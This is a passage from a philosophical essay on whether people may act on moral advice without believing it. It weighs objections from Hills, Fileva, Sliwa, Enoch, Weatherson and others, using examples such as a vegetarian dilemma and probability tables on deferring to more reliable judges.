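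Even if Fletcher is right, you can still turn round and go back to your hotel. You can miss a fight without resenting boxers, and if you have formed no judgment about boxing, your feelings have no judgment to clash with. He quotes Kant making a parallel point about taste. A man who doesn't find a poem beautiful will not come to approve of it inwardly because a hundred people praise it, but he may act as if he liked it. On the strongest version of Fletcher's view, pure moral deference in belief is impossible, so many people who seem to have adopted a friend's moral opinion may only be acting as if they held it.

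The exceptions are acts whose point is to express a feeling. Suppose your brother tells you that you owe your sister an apology, and you can't see that you did anything wrong. You can take his advice and tell her you are sorry, and it may do some good, but she could reasonably feel let down if she found out why you said it. The same goes for thanking or forgiving someone. But people ask for moral advice about many other things, and you don't need to feel anything in particular to return a wallet or give up bacon.

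Andreas Mogensen (2017), on Fileva's summary, holds that moral judgments based on testimony are problematic because they are not authentic. This objection might apply to action at least as well as to belief, since people who worry about authenticity often worry about living by someone else's values. It applies to Eleanor only in part. She now eats as her friend thinks she should, but she does so because she cares about not doing wrong, and that concern is her own. She also hasn't substituted her friend's opinion for her own.

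The objection from authenticity also carries less weight against action. Fileva objects that authenticity counts for nothing until we have met the demands of morality, so it can't explain why we shouldn't defer systematically if that gave us the best chance of being right. This seems most convincing where other people bear the consequences. A landlord who is about to evict a family unjustly can't defend the eviction as true to himself. An opinion he never acts on does less harm, so he has more room to care whether it is really his. Mogensen can accept all of this, because according to Fileva he is trying to explain why people feel uneasy about moral deference, and leaves open whether they should avoid it.

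### Thinking for oneself as a duty to others

Fileva thinks all these explanations mistakenly look at one believer in isolation. Her own explanation starts from the community. At least in Western societies, she argues, we expect nearly every adult to help work out what is right, much as we expect citizens to take part in politics. We leave physics to physicists because we think this is the best way to get physics right, but in ethics we want to hear everyone's arguments and intuitions, so we discourage people from habitually letting others do their moral reasoning. This creates a presumption against moral deference that doesn't exist for ordinary factual matters. Deferring can still be justified in particular cases, for instance when the stakes are high and it gives the best chance of reaching the truth. Fileva accepts that some religious and traditional societies divide moral reasoning less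 equally, though she thinks they risk becoming repressive and are more exposed to the errors of whoever is in charge.

If Eleanor simply adopts her friend's belief, the people around her lose an independent view. They will hear two people say that eating meat is wrong, with only one person's thinking behind it. If she gives up meat but keeps saying she can't see what is wrong with it, they can still take her doubts into account.

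Fileva separates autonomy in judgment from autonomy in action. A private who obeys an order he considers wrong compromises his autonomy in action, but may keep his own opinion of the order. She also discusses a scene in Shakespeare's *Henry V* in which the King, in disguise, tells the soldiers Williams and Bates that his cause is just. Williams answers that they don't know this, and Bates adds that they needn't try to find out, because if the cause is wrong, their obedience clears them of the crime. Both men are willing to fight, but neither will say whether the war is just. Fileva thinks they are not fully doing their part, since they ought to form a judgment and object if they conclude that the war is unjust.

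On her account, then, Bates can be at fault because he has stopped asking, even though he has not deferred in belief. Eleanor could also stop asking, but giving up meat doesn't require her to. One complication is that people learn from what others do as well as from what they say. If everyone at a dinner refuses the lamb, a visitor may assume that each of them has concluded that eating it is wrong, when they are all following the same friend. Fileva also notes that we encourage people to act on their own moral judgments, sometimes in defiance of legitimate authority, so the practices she describes are not neutral about deference in action.

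Acting on someone else's judgment for long enough can also look undignified. Fileva quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted that serving Lord Darlington was worthwhile and reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. Stevens would hardly have more to be proud of if he had served just as faithfully without ever deciding whether Lord Darlington was right.

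Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, turns the worry about habits into a general objection to moral deference, which she takes to include acting on moral testimony as well as believing it. She argues that repeated moral deference is bad, other things being equal, to the extent that it interferes with our capacity for practical deliberation, because each time we defer we miss a chance to exercise and develop that capacity. This objection applies directly to action. A woman who calls her friend before every hard decision and does what the friend says loses practice at deciding, whether or not she also believes what her friend tells her.

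Deferring takes deliberation too, since Eleanor had to assess her friend's judgment and the stakes. But that is a narrower skill than working out what might be wrong with eating meat, and she could become very good at it without improving at anything else. A better defence of Eleanor is that she has asked about one thing, once, and Covaci objects to deferring repeatedly.

### Whether asserting, believing and acting have different standards

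Another argument for pessimism is that people who form moral beliefs on testimony are disposed to say things they aren't entitled to say. People who believe something are usually disposed to assert it, but plausibly, nobody should flatly assert that something is wrong unless she understands why and could explain it to a mature listener. If Eleanor announces at dinner that eating meat is wrong, she leads people to think that she has worked this out. Some of them would not take her word for it if they knew she was only repeating a friend. This seldom matters with non-moral claims. If Carol tells Simon that the tables for a reception have arrived, he may assume that she saw them, but he is unlikely to mind if she heard it from Nancy.

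This argument does not count against acting without belief. Eleanor is undecided, so she has no inclination to tell people that eating meat is wrong. Refusing the lamb may suggest that she has made up her mind, but she can explain that a friend she trusts thinks it is wrong and that she would rather be careful. But a believer can be just as frank, and would mislead nobody by saying, "I think it's wrong, but I only have a friend's word for it." So the argument gives people good reason to be careful about how they pass on moral testimony, but only a weak reason not to believe it.

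Asserting, believing and acting might each have their own standard. Other people rely on what we assert, so they can reasonably expect us to have more behind it than we need for an opinion we keep to ourselves. An opinion still matters, because we use it to answer further questions, as Eleanor might use a belief about meat to decide what to think of leather or of her brother. Decisions about how to act are different again, because they often can't wait. Eleanor can stay silent or undecided about meat for as long as she likes, but she has to eat something tonight, and choosing the bacon is no more neutral than choosing the lentils. If she doesn't yet understand the issue, she can only go by the best evidence she has, which includes her friend's opinion.

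Acting on a claim can still require more assurance than believing or asserting it. A walker might believe that a mushroom is edible, and say so, yet sensibly decline to eat it. How sure we need to be before acting depends on what will happen if we are wrong. Eleanor needs little assurance before giving up bacon, because doing so is a small sacrifice and wrongs nobody. She would need much more before breaking into a farm at night to release the pigs, even if the same friend told her that this was right. A pessimist can fairly apply different standards to belief and action, but he can't assume that action will be easier to justify.

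### Can a moral reason count against a belief?

Many of these objections are moral ones, based on the claim that deference harms one's character or neglects a duty to other people. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, find it puzzling that such moral considerations should count against a belief. If a reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, that is evidence that it is wrong. The belief's effect on her character has no bearing on whether it is true. According to evidentialism, the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief, that effect therefore gives her no reason to believe or disbelieve anything.

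Reisner and Van Weelden reject the strict form of evidentialism. They think people can have practical or moral reasons for belief, and that some of these fit easily with the truth. Suppose Larry has an illness from which he will recover only if he believes he will. If he believes it, his belief will be true, so he gives up nothing by having it. They call reasons like Larry's convergent, and reasons that go against the evidence or the truth non-convergent. For example, two sociologists getting married may be unable to promise sincerely to stay together for ever unless they believe they will, although they know the odds are against it. A pessimist who tells people not to believe a reliable moral expert is relying on a non-convergent reason. To show that they shouldn't defer all things considered, he also has to argue that this reason outweighs the evidence and the moral benefits of being right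 combined.

Reisner and Van Weelden illustrate the difficulty for pessimists, who object to moral deference, with the case of Gillian. She runs aground on an island where the inhabitants are at war with each other and with all visitors. She meets one of them and hears more coming. She can escape with little risk to herself only if she fires her ship's harpoon gun at someone who may mean her no harm. Gillian is not a moral expert and has no time to think. She could carry an e-reader that flashes an expert's moral beliefs onto her glasses, or she could take a pill that speeds up her own moral reasoning, so that she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached with more time. The expert is more likely to be right, yet pessimists apparently have to recommend the pill. Reisner and Van Weelden think there is something self-indulgent about this, since other people on the island may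 die if Gillian gets it wrong. They don't dispute the weaker claim that there is some reason not to defer, but they find it rather uninteresting.

Their argument relies on the stipulations that Gillian does what she judges she ought to do and that having more true moral beliefs will make her act better. If she could follow the e-reader without believing it, her lack of belief would not endanger anyone else. The moral case for believing the expert would then be much weaker, and the pessimist would mainly have to explain why she should withhold a belief that her evidence supports. Hopkins's point helps a little with that remaining problem, since a norm of withholding belief never requires anyone to believe anything false. It is therefore much easier for pessimists to defend asking people not to believe moral testimony if they let people act on it. It is a separate question whether Gillian,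 frightened and holding a harpoon gun, could follow the e-reader without believing it.

The puzzle also suggests that if the objection to deference is a moral reason, perhaps pessimists should have directed it at action rather than belief. Moral reasons are most obviously reasons for and against doing things, and nobody finds it strange to refrain from an act because it would be bad for one's character.

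This inference is too quick, because a moral reason against some acts need not count against the act in question. Suppose believing an expert is bad because one does so without understanding, or without the right feelings. That may well be a reason against some acts, but only those that produce such beliefs or leave them as they are. Reisner and Van Weelden imagine offering Gillian a second pill, which would make her believe everything experts tell her. Taking it would be an action, and they assume for most of their argument that the reasons for taking it derive from the reasons for having the beliefs. A pessimist could tell Gillian to refuse this pill, or tell Eleanor to keep thinking about what her friend said. But giving up bacon doesn't produce a moral belief, except perhaps slowly and by habit, so a reason not to acquire beliefs on trust is not by itself a reason to keep eating it.

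The inference works better for objections that concerned action in the first place, such as Nickel's. Even there, it shows only that the objection is the right kind of reason, which may still be a weak one. When Eleanor decides what to eat, she has to weigh her interest in acting for reasons she understands against the interests of the pigs.

The table below sorts the objections by whether they still apply to someone who does as she is told without forming a belief about whether the act is right. An objection that applies may be outweighed.

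| Objection to moral deference | Does it apply to acting without believing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel: people should grasp the reasons for what they do | Yes | Those whom an act affects can ask for its justification, whatever the agent believes. |
| Covaci: repeated deference weakens practical deliberation | Yes, if the person does it repeatedly | Doing as one is told takes the place of deciding for oneself. |
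| Hills: deference does not provide understanding | In part | The agent still doesn't respond to the reasons directly, but the question stays open for her. |
| Howell: deference shows or causes a lack of integrated virtue | In part | The act may not reflect her virtues, but she has no isolated belief. |
| Mogensen: the judgment is not authentic | In part | She acts on another person's view, but out of her own concern to do right. |
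| Fileva: everyone should contribute to moral inquiry | In part | She can keep thinking and voice her doubts, or she can stop, like Bates. |
| Fletcher: testimony does not produce the right feelings | No, except for acts that express feelings | Most acts don't require any particular feeling. |
| Deferential belief does not entitle anyone to assert moral claims | No | Without the belief, she is not disposed to make the assertion. |

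## Whether following moral advice can deserve praise

Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that Eleanor gives it up because her friend tells her it is wrong. She has done the right thing, but it is less clear that she deserves credit for it. A right act has moral worth when the agent deserves credit for doing right. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath and Hills both argue that an act cannot have moral worth if the agent relies on moral deference, as Eleanor does.

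Kant illustrates moral worth with two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one from duty and the other because an honest reputation is good for business. Kant thinks only the dutiful shopkeeper's act has moral worth. The usual explanation is that the other shopkeeper does the right thing by accident, since he would cheat his customers if it paid better. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, report that almost everyone in the debate denies moral worth to acts that are right only by accident. Philosophers disagree about which motives make a right act more than an accident.

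The shopkeeper in Hills's example, who gives the right change on someone's word, makes a third. He needn't be selfish, and may want very much to treat his customers properly. Her argument against giving him credit runs as follows:

1. A right act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who acts on pure moral testimony does the act because another person called it right, and that is not one of the reasons that make it right.
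3. So someone who acts on pure moral testimony may do the right thing, but the act has no moral worth.

Giving the correct change is presumably right because the money belongs to the customer, and the third shopkeeper doesn't act for that reason. If the argument succeeds, Eleanor gets no credit for giving up meat, whether or not she believes her friend.

### Whether someone's word can make an act right

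One reply is that people can pass on reasons as well as verdicts. Someone might tell the shopkeeper that he must hand over the coins because they belong to the customer. He may not see why that settles the matter, but he can take it on trust and hand them over because they are hers. Jones and Schroeter think that denying that people can respond properly to second-hand reasons has drawbacks. If we won't take reasons from each other, and also trust ourselves too much, we will be bad at deliberating together. Hills would say that this shopkeeper still doesn't understand the reason he is acting on. The reply also doesn't apply to someone who hears only a verdict.

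Julia Markovits's reply does cover pure testimony. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) argues that an act has moral worth when the reasons that motivate the agent are the reasons that morally justify the act, which is close to Hills's first premise. She rejects the second premise because she thinks that what is right for a person depends on that person's evidence. Hills reports Markovits's example of a doctor who has good evidence that a certain medicine will work best. The doctor has good reason to prescribe it, even if it later proves to have unexpected side effects. If the doctor tells a patient to take it, the patient has good reason to take it too. A patient who takes it on that basis, and is otherwise well motivated, seems to have done the right thing for the right reason.

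Philosophers disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on the agent's evidence. Howard, in *One Desire Too Many*, distinguishes objective rightness, which doesn't depend on what the agent is in a position to know, from subjective rightness, which does. If rightness is objective, taking the medicine is right because it will cure the patient, and the doctor's word is only evidence that it will. Markovits needs rightness to be subjective, so that the doctor's word can be part of what makes taking the medicine right.

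The step from medicine to morals is also open to question. The doctor tells her patient what the medicine will do, and most people agree that factual evidence can affect what someone ought to do. Whether moral evidence can is more controversial. Suppose that in 1820 the wisest people a planter knows tell him that it is right to own slaves. Few of us would conclude that it was right for him to own them. Markovits could answer that the planter also saw how his slaves lived, which gave him plenty of evidence that it was wrong. But it would be odd if having less of that evidence could have made it right.

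Hills has a different worry. A friend who sees what is wrong with eating meat has moral expertise that Eleanor lacks, just as the doctor can assess how well the medicine works while the patient responds only to what the doctor says. Hills can explain this difference by saying that only the friend's act has moral worth. If both acts do, she thinks it is unclear how Markovits could recognise any difference between them.

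Markovits seems to have an answer, though. In *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains*, she argues that moral worth is only one of several things that deserve moral admiration, and discusses saintliness, heroism and sagacity separately (Markovits 2012). So she could admire the friend's wisdom and still give Eleanor credit for listening. Similarly, we admire a doctor's skill, but we don't think a patient's lack of medical training makes it any less sensible of her to take the medicine.

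### Sliwa's dilemma, and her alternative

In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa argues that moral advice raises a dilemma for anyone who ties praise to right-making reasons. When people don't know what is right, it is sometimes good for them to ask for advice and rely on it. If only features such as the suffering of animals count as right-making reasons, people who do this deserve no praise. But if we understand right-making reasons more loosely, we give moral worth to wrong acts by unsavoury characters.

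To illustrate the second half of the dilemma, suppose a young man grew up in a criminal gang with his uncle, who has given him sound advice on everything he could check. The uncle tells him that it is right to beat up a shopkeeper who has stopped paying for protection, and he does it for that reason. If a trusted adviser's word can make an act right for the person who hears it, the nephew has apparently done the right thing for the right reason. Plausibly, the friend's word counts and the uncle's does not, because only the friend is a good judge of right and wrong. But then what is right no longer depends only on the agent's evidence, since the nephew may have as much evidence for trusting his uncle as Eleanor has for trusting her friend.

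In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Sliwa rejects Hills's first premise. She thinks an act has moral worth if and only if the agent is motivated by both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right. The third shopkeeper can meet both conditions, because he wants to do right and can learn from a reliable informant that giving the correct change is right, even if he has no idea why. The nephew gets no credit because his act was wrong, so he could not have known that it was right.

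Sliwa's argument for requiring knowledge is again about luck. Howard quotes her example of Jean, whose friend has missed the bus and is worried about being late for an important meeting. Jean gives her friend a lift to spare her the embarrassment, and we can assume this is right. Sliwa says it is still a fluke that Jean did the right thing, because sparing a friend embarrassment is not always right, for instance if a neighbour's life depends on Jean's help at the same moment. If Jean had known that giving the lift was right, she could not so easily have gone wrong.

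Howard replies that an act can have moral worth even if it is lucky in this way. He seems to be right about Jean, since it is harsh to refuse her credit because of an emergency that never happened, especially if she would have noticed it and stopped the car. Zoë Johnson King defends a weaker view than Sliwa's. She holds that the agent must deliberately do the right thing, which requires believing that the act is right but not knowing it.

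If Sliwa is right, people who act on moral testimony without believing it may lose credit for doing the right thing. Knowing something normally involves believing it. If Eleanor believes her reliable friend, she may know that eating meat is wrong, and can deserve credit for giving it up. If she gives it up while still undecided, she doesn't know this, so she seems to deserve none. She doesn't meet Johnson King's weaker condition either, because she doesn't believe that eating meat is wrong. A pessimist who advises her to follow her friend without believing her may therefore deprive her of credit she could have had.

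The pessimist can answer that Eleanor still believes she ought to follow her friend's advice, and may well know this if her assessment of her friend is sound. She could then deserve credit for being careful, though not for avoiding something she knew to be wrong.

### Whether it is a fetish to care about doing right

Some philosophers are suspicious of the wish to do what is right, which has a central role in Sliwa's view. In a passage from 1994 that Tal and Tierney quote, Michael Smith says that good people care directly about things like honesty, fairness, and the welfare of their children and friends. He thinks that caring only about doing what one believes to be right, whatever that turns out to be, is "a fetish or moral vice". Howard compares this to wanting a cheap plastic trophy without caring whether you are the champion.

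The third shopkeeper is open to this charge. He gives the right change because he wants to do right, and for all Hills tells us, he would have kept the money if his informant had told him that was right. Arpaly tests this kind of motive with two characters in *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*. Diana cares about doing what is right, while Deirdre cares about the things that make acts right, such as other people's welfare. Both behave well until a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre decides she doesn't care what morality requires and keeps refusing.

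People who defer risk ending up like Diana whenever their adviser makes a mistake, but most are probably not much like her. If Eleanor's friend later told her that it is fine to torment pigs for fun, we would expect Eleanor to refuse to join in. Her refusal would show that she cares about pigs as well as about doing right.

Defenders of the wish to do right point out that other good motives can mislead people too. Tal and Tierney mention Barbara Herman's example of someone who kindly helps a person struggling with a heavy painting, and so aids an art thief. A helper who also wanted to do right would at least have had a reason to ask whose painting it was. Howard accepts that the wish to do right is useful when our other concerns are too weak to move us, but he thinks it is then valuable only as a means. He suspects that Smith's complaint should apply only to people who have no other motive.

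People who ask for moral advice often have the concerns that Smith admires but don't know how to weigh them. Howell gives the example of a man who asks his priest whether he may lie to his parents, and we would hardly conclude that the man has stopped caring about them. This reply works less well for someone like Urkel, who has to ask whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, because he has no such concerns to weigh.

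Tal and Tierney think that wanting to do right and caring about what makes acts right can both affect an act's moral worth. They argue from wrong acts, where they think each motive can affect how much the agent is to blame. Arpaly thinks we have to choose between the two. Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong. On her reading, Huck helps Jim because he has gradually discovered Jim's humanity. If caring about what makes acts right is enough, Huck deserves credit.

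If acting from the wish to do right is also enough for moral worth, Arpaly argues, then people who act purely from that wish are not to blame when they do wrong through an honest mistake about morality. But if honestly believing that an act is right removes the blame for it, honestly believing that an act is wrong should remove the credit. She gives the example of a woman who believes some vitamins are poison but gives them to a man anyway, because she enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. The vitamins do him good, but she deserves no credit. By the same reasoning, Huck deserves no credit either, because he believes he is doing wrong, so the two motives can't both give acts moral worth.

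This comparison is not fully convincing. The woman with the pills doesn't care whether the man lives or dies, which may explain why she deserves no credit, whereas Huck cares a great deal about Jim. Arpaly thinks the woman's belief is enough by itself, but the example doesn't show this.

Huck has also heard all his life that helping a slave escape is wrong, so people who admire him admire someone who acts against the moral testimony he has received. It doesn't follow that they should admire people who ignore good advice. Huck's society was a terrible judge of slavery, and pessimists and optimists disagree about what to do when the adviser is good.

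### Refusing advice in order to deserve credit

Even if Hills is right about the third shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may have had no reason to act differently. Whether an act is right, whether it is permissible to choose it on someone's word, and whether the agent deserves credit are separate questions. All three shopkeepers do the right thing. Arpaly (2002) points out in *Moral Worth* that we can think giving to charity is desirable because it promotes happiness, and still praise someone who donates for that reason more than someone who is thinking of her taxes. But we would not tell the second donor to wait until her motives improve before giving. Similarly, the third shopkeeper may be free to act on what he heard even if he deserves no credit for it.

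Being willing to defer might even be a good trait without earning moral worth. As Arpaly explains, Kant thought that some motives deserve praise and encouragement because they tend to lead people to do right, but do not deserve esteem. Nathaniel Sharadin proposes that consequentialists should tie moral worth to the motives it would be best to have. For a poor judge of right and wrong, these might well include a readiness to defer. A blog post, *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction* (2018), objects that Sharadin confuses motives it is fortunate to have with motives it is fitting to have. The objection seems right, but a poor judge still has good reason to want the fortunate ones.

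To see whether a lack of moral worth could be a reason to refuse advice, suppose a head teacher is about to expel a boy for fighting. Her deputy tells her that this would be unjust, but she can't see why. She is right in 60 per cent of such cases, he is right in 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree 42 times, and he will be right in 36 of those. If she overrules him in order to have a chance of deserving credit, she will do the right thing in about one disagreement out of seven. In the other six she will do the wrong thing and get no credit, since wrong acts have no moral worth. If Sliwa is right, she may not need to take this risk, because she could deserve credit for following a deputy who was reliable enough to give her knowledge.

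Overruling the deputy in order to deserve credit is also somewhat self-defeating. What the boy did and what will happen to him if he has to leave are reasons for or against expelling him, but whether the head teacher will deserve credit is not. If she overrules her deputy for that reason, she is rather like the shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of his reputation. She might then think about the case itself for good reasons, but her choice to decide it alone also affects the boy, and she didn't make that choice for his sake.

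If there is time, she should ask the deputy to explain. If she comes to see why the expulsion would be unjust, she can protect the boy and deserve credit by Hills's standard. If the hearing is this afternoon and she still can't see why, the prospect of credit is a poor reason to go ahead.

The wish to deserve credit matters more when a mistake would harm nobody else. Suppose a woman wonders whether she has a duty to develop her talents and take up the piano again. If she would rather decide for herself than ask a wiser friend, at worst she wastes some of her own evenings. The wish for credit could also break a tie between her own judgment and that of an adviser who is no more reliable than she is.

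Lewis extends the objection from acts to attitudes in *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes*. Lewis argues that attitudes with moral worth are more valuable than merely fitting ones, and that moral deference interferes with having them. If Eleanor disapproves of eating meat only because her friend does, her disapproval may be fitting but have no moral worth. This version of the objection may be more useful to pessimists who want to separate belief from action, because if Eleanor has already stopped eating meat, the pigs are no worse off if she waits to disapprove of it until she can see for herself what is wrong with it.

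## The argument that refusing to defer is reckless

A head teacher who overrules a more reliable deputy in order to deserve credit has a poor reason for what she does. On Enoch's view she may also be acting wrongly, because she runs a larger risk than she needs to of treating a boy unjustly. *Moral Deference*, Enoch's abstract of his argument, treats deference as part of a wider question about how people should act when they are uncertain. The argument runs as follows:

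1. Other things being equal, a person must minimise the risk that what she does is wrong.
2. Deferring to a more reliable moral judge sometimes minimises this risk.
3. So people must sometimes defer.

The conclusion follows only if other things are equal in at least some of the cases the second premise describes. Enoch thinks they are, and that deferring in such cases can be admirable as well as obligatory. His example of the war vote, whose narrator usually ends up agreeing with his colleague Alon about their country's wars, seems to be one of them. If the narrator votes Alon's way, he gives up little except the chance to follow his own opinion. If he votes the other way and Alon is right, he helps to pay for an unjust war.

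The argument bears more directly on action than on belief. If the narrator votes against the war while still thinking it justified, he lowers the risk of doing wrong as much as if Alon had convinced him. If he believes Alon but votes for the war out of party loyalty, he doesn't lower it at all. His beliefs matter only because they are likely to affect what he does, now or later. So a pessimist who objects only to deference in belief can accept all three steps. One who also objects to deference in action has to reject a premise or show that other things are seldom equal.

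### How far a better judge lowers the risk

An invented example, which is not Enoch's, shows what the second premise amounts to. You edit a newspaper and have to decide whether to print a minister's private letters. You get such questions right 70 per cent of the time, and a retired editor whom you consult gets them right 90 per cent of the time. How you could know this is a further problem. Suppose also that her mistakes are independent of yours, that printing is always either wrong or required, and that neither answer is more likely than the other before anyone has thought about the case. In 100 cases, you can expect these results:

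| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You are right | 63 | 7 |
| You are wrong | 27 | 3 |

You disagree in 34 cases, and she is right in 27 of them, or 79 per cent. This is less than her usual 90 per cent because your disagreement is some evidence that she has made a mistake. But if you go by your own opinion whenever you disagree, you will be wrong in almost four out of five of those cases.

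Her mistakes may not be independent of yours, particularly if she trained you. Suppose that whenever she is wrong, you are wrong too. Then you disagree in only 20 cases, and she is right in all of them. An adviser whose mistakes you share is therefore a better guide than an independent one when you disagree with her, but her agreement is weaker evidence that you are right. When you agree with her, you are both wrong over 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an independent adviser.

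The assumption that neither answer is more likely beforehand also makes a large difference. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 stories you plan to print ought to be printed. You will think a story is fine and she will object to it in 27 of the 100 bad cases and 63 of the 900 good ones. Her objection is then right only 30 per cent of the time, even though she is a much better judge than you. So to tell whether an adviser's objection is probably right, you need to know how often the things you plan to do are wrong, as well as that she is more reliable overall.

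The calculation so far leaves out how grave each wrong would be. If she tells you to print the letters and you doubt it, then under the original assumptions printing them has a 21 per cent chance of wrongly exposing someone's private life, and holding them back has a 79 per cent chance of wrongly keeping something from your readers. The expected wrong of each choice is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by how grave the wrong would be. Holding the letters back has the smaller expected wrong if wrongly printing them is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as grave as wrongly holding them back.

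Perhaps the letters describe the psychiatric illness of the minister's teenage son, and wrongly printing them would be ten times as grave as wrongly holding them back. If we count the lesser wrong as 1, the expected wrong is about 2.1 for printing and about 0.8 for holding back. You should probably hold them back because the expected wrong is lower, even though this makes you almost four times as likely to do the wrong thing.

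They agree if she is the one who objects. If you want to print the letters and she says it would be wrong, printing has a 79 per cent chance of being the graver wrong, so its expected wrong is about 7.9, against 0.2 for holding back. This is why a veto is usually easier to follow than a go-ahead to a grave act. Even in the version where her objections are right only 30 per cent of the time, you should heed one if wrongly printing is more than about 2.3 times as grave as wrongly holding back.

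None of this gives vetoes a special status. If the letters show that a bridge is about to collapse, wrongly withholding them is the worse mistake, so you should hesitate to follow her veto. But people often ask for advice about things they could leave undone without wronging anybody, and then following a veto inconveniences them at most.

The same difference between chance and gravity arises when the uncertainty is not moral. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Drug B will probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Almost everyone thinks that she should prescribe B. Yet she knows that B is not the best treatment, so if giving anything but the best were wrong, prescribing B would certainly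 be wrong, while prescribing A would have only an even chance of being wrong. The first premise is therefore more plausible if minimising risk means minimising expected gravity, and on that reading it does not always require doing what the better judge says.

### Weatherson's case against moral caution

Weatherson (2014) rejects the first premise in *Running Risks Morally* because he thinks there is nothing wrong with moral recklessness as such. He compares three women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it contains syrup, but it could be arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, and has concluded after careful study that eating meat is permissible, though she has some doubts. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant and has reached a similar conclusion about abortion. All three are right, and all three have a safe alternative. Weatherson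 thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the syrup, but that Martha may eat the steak and Agnes may have the abortion. He admits this is not very intuitive.

One of his arguments is that a simple rule of caution leads to absurdity. The rule says that if one option might be wrong and another is definitely permissible, choosing the first is wrong. Suppose Martha is certain of this rule, and certain that eating tofu is permissible. If she has the slightest doubt that eating steak is permissible, she can infer that it is wrong. So to be coherent, she has to be certain either that eating steak is permissible or that it is wrong, although the ethics of meat is an obvious thing to be unsure about.

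This works against the simple rule, but a defender of Enoch can avoid it by distinguishing two wrongs. Martha can doubt whether eating steak wrongs the cow and still be sure that eating it while in doubt would be careless. Weatherson mentions a similar proposal by Ted Lockhart, who calls the risky choice irrational instead of wrong. Weatherson tries to show that nobody should have wanted such a proposal, rather than refuting each one separately.

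Weatherson draws an analogy with a person's own good. Bob has a colleague who thinks that appreciating beauty makes a life go better, whether or not one enjoys it. Bob is fairly sure that this is false, and it is. He can recognise good paintings but doesn't enjoy them. He could visit a gallery on his way home without giving up anything significant, but he doesn't. If the colleague were right, Bob would be missing something important, but Weatherson thinks he is perfectly rational, unlike someone who risks putting arsenic in his own cake. Bob's only motive for visiting the gallery would be a concern for his own welfare, whatever that turns out to be, whereas a sensible person cares about things like health and friendship. Similarly, Martha's only motive for refusing the steak would be a concern for morality as such, which Smith calls a fetish.

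The analogy depends on Bob having no special reason to trust his colleague's judgment. Suppose that they have often disagreed about what would make Bob's life better, and that Bob has nearly always come to see that the colleague was right. Walking past the gallery then looks rather foolish. Weatherson's cases involve people who are rightly almost certain, whereas Enoch's involve people who have good evidence that someone else judges better. So one can share Weatherson's intuition about Martha and still think that the narrator should vote with Alon.

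Weatherson discusses one case of moral advice, taken from D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans. His ethics committee of ten agrees that plan B is permissible, but four members think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank can't look into the matter himself, and he chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. This seems outrageous, and Moller takes it to show that moral risk matters. Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to take his committee seriously in any case. He adds that the four members must either know facts or hold a philosophical theory that Frank doesn't. If they know more facts, Frank is taking an ordinary factual risk. If they are merely convinced Kantians, and everyone agrees about what the plans will do to whom, Weatherson thinks Frank can ignore them.

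There seems to be a third possibility. Frank and the committee may all know that patients will sign the consent form an hour before surgery, but only the four dissenters recognise this as pressure. They have no extra facts or theory, and are just better at recognising pressure, much as the women whom Peter should listen to are better at recognising sexism. If Frank heeds them because he doesn't want to bully sick people, his motive is not a fetish. Weatherson accepts motives like this one, and allows that the risk of being cowardly, or of free-riding on others, can be a reason not to do something, though often a weak one. He rejects an additional concern to avoid wrongness itself. His objection therefore applies much less to an adviser who says "that would be cruel" than to one who says only "that would be wrong".

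It also applies less to people who believe what the adviser tells them. Weatherson calls someone a hypocrite if she believes that eating meat is probably wrong and eats it anyway for the sake of a tastier lunch. But he doesn't think that merely having some doubt makes one a hypocrite. In his example, Annie receives evidence that makes her slightly less sure that her brother is innocent of something horrible, and she can value their relationship exactly as much as before. Weatherson could therefore reproach Eleanor if she believed her friend about meat and went on eating bacon, but not if her confidence that eating meat is wrong only rose from 30 to 45 per cent. That seems too generous to someone who stays undecided in the face of good advice, especially if she does so because she wants to eat bacon.

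Weatherson's last argument is about guidance. Many people want a rule for moral uncertainty because "do what is actually right" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what is right. But the people who propose such rules disagree about them. Weatherson imagines a woman who divides her confidence between three moral theories. In the table, 0 means that an option is permissible according to a theory, and a negative number measures how bad the option is according to that theory.

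| Option | Theory X (50% likely) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance that it is permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

(Weatherson prints −2 as the expected value of D, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Lockhart tells her to do what is most probably permissible, which is B. Andrew Sepielli tells her to maximise expected moral value, which means D. She chooses C, to avoid what either of them considers worst. The right option is a fourth, which she thinks is horrible. Weatherson concludes that people might sincerely reject any theory's standard for judging them, so the standard may as well be what really matters.

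Lockhart and Sepielli conflict when the chance of doing wrong and the gravity of the wrong favor different choices, as in the newspaper example. A complete theory of moral risk would have to resolve this conflict, but Enoch needs only some cases in which people must defer. Both rules require refraining when a more reliable adviser is probably right that a grave act would be wrong, and refraining would be a minor wrong at worst.

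### Harman on knowledge and excuses

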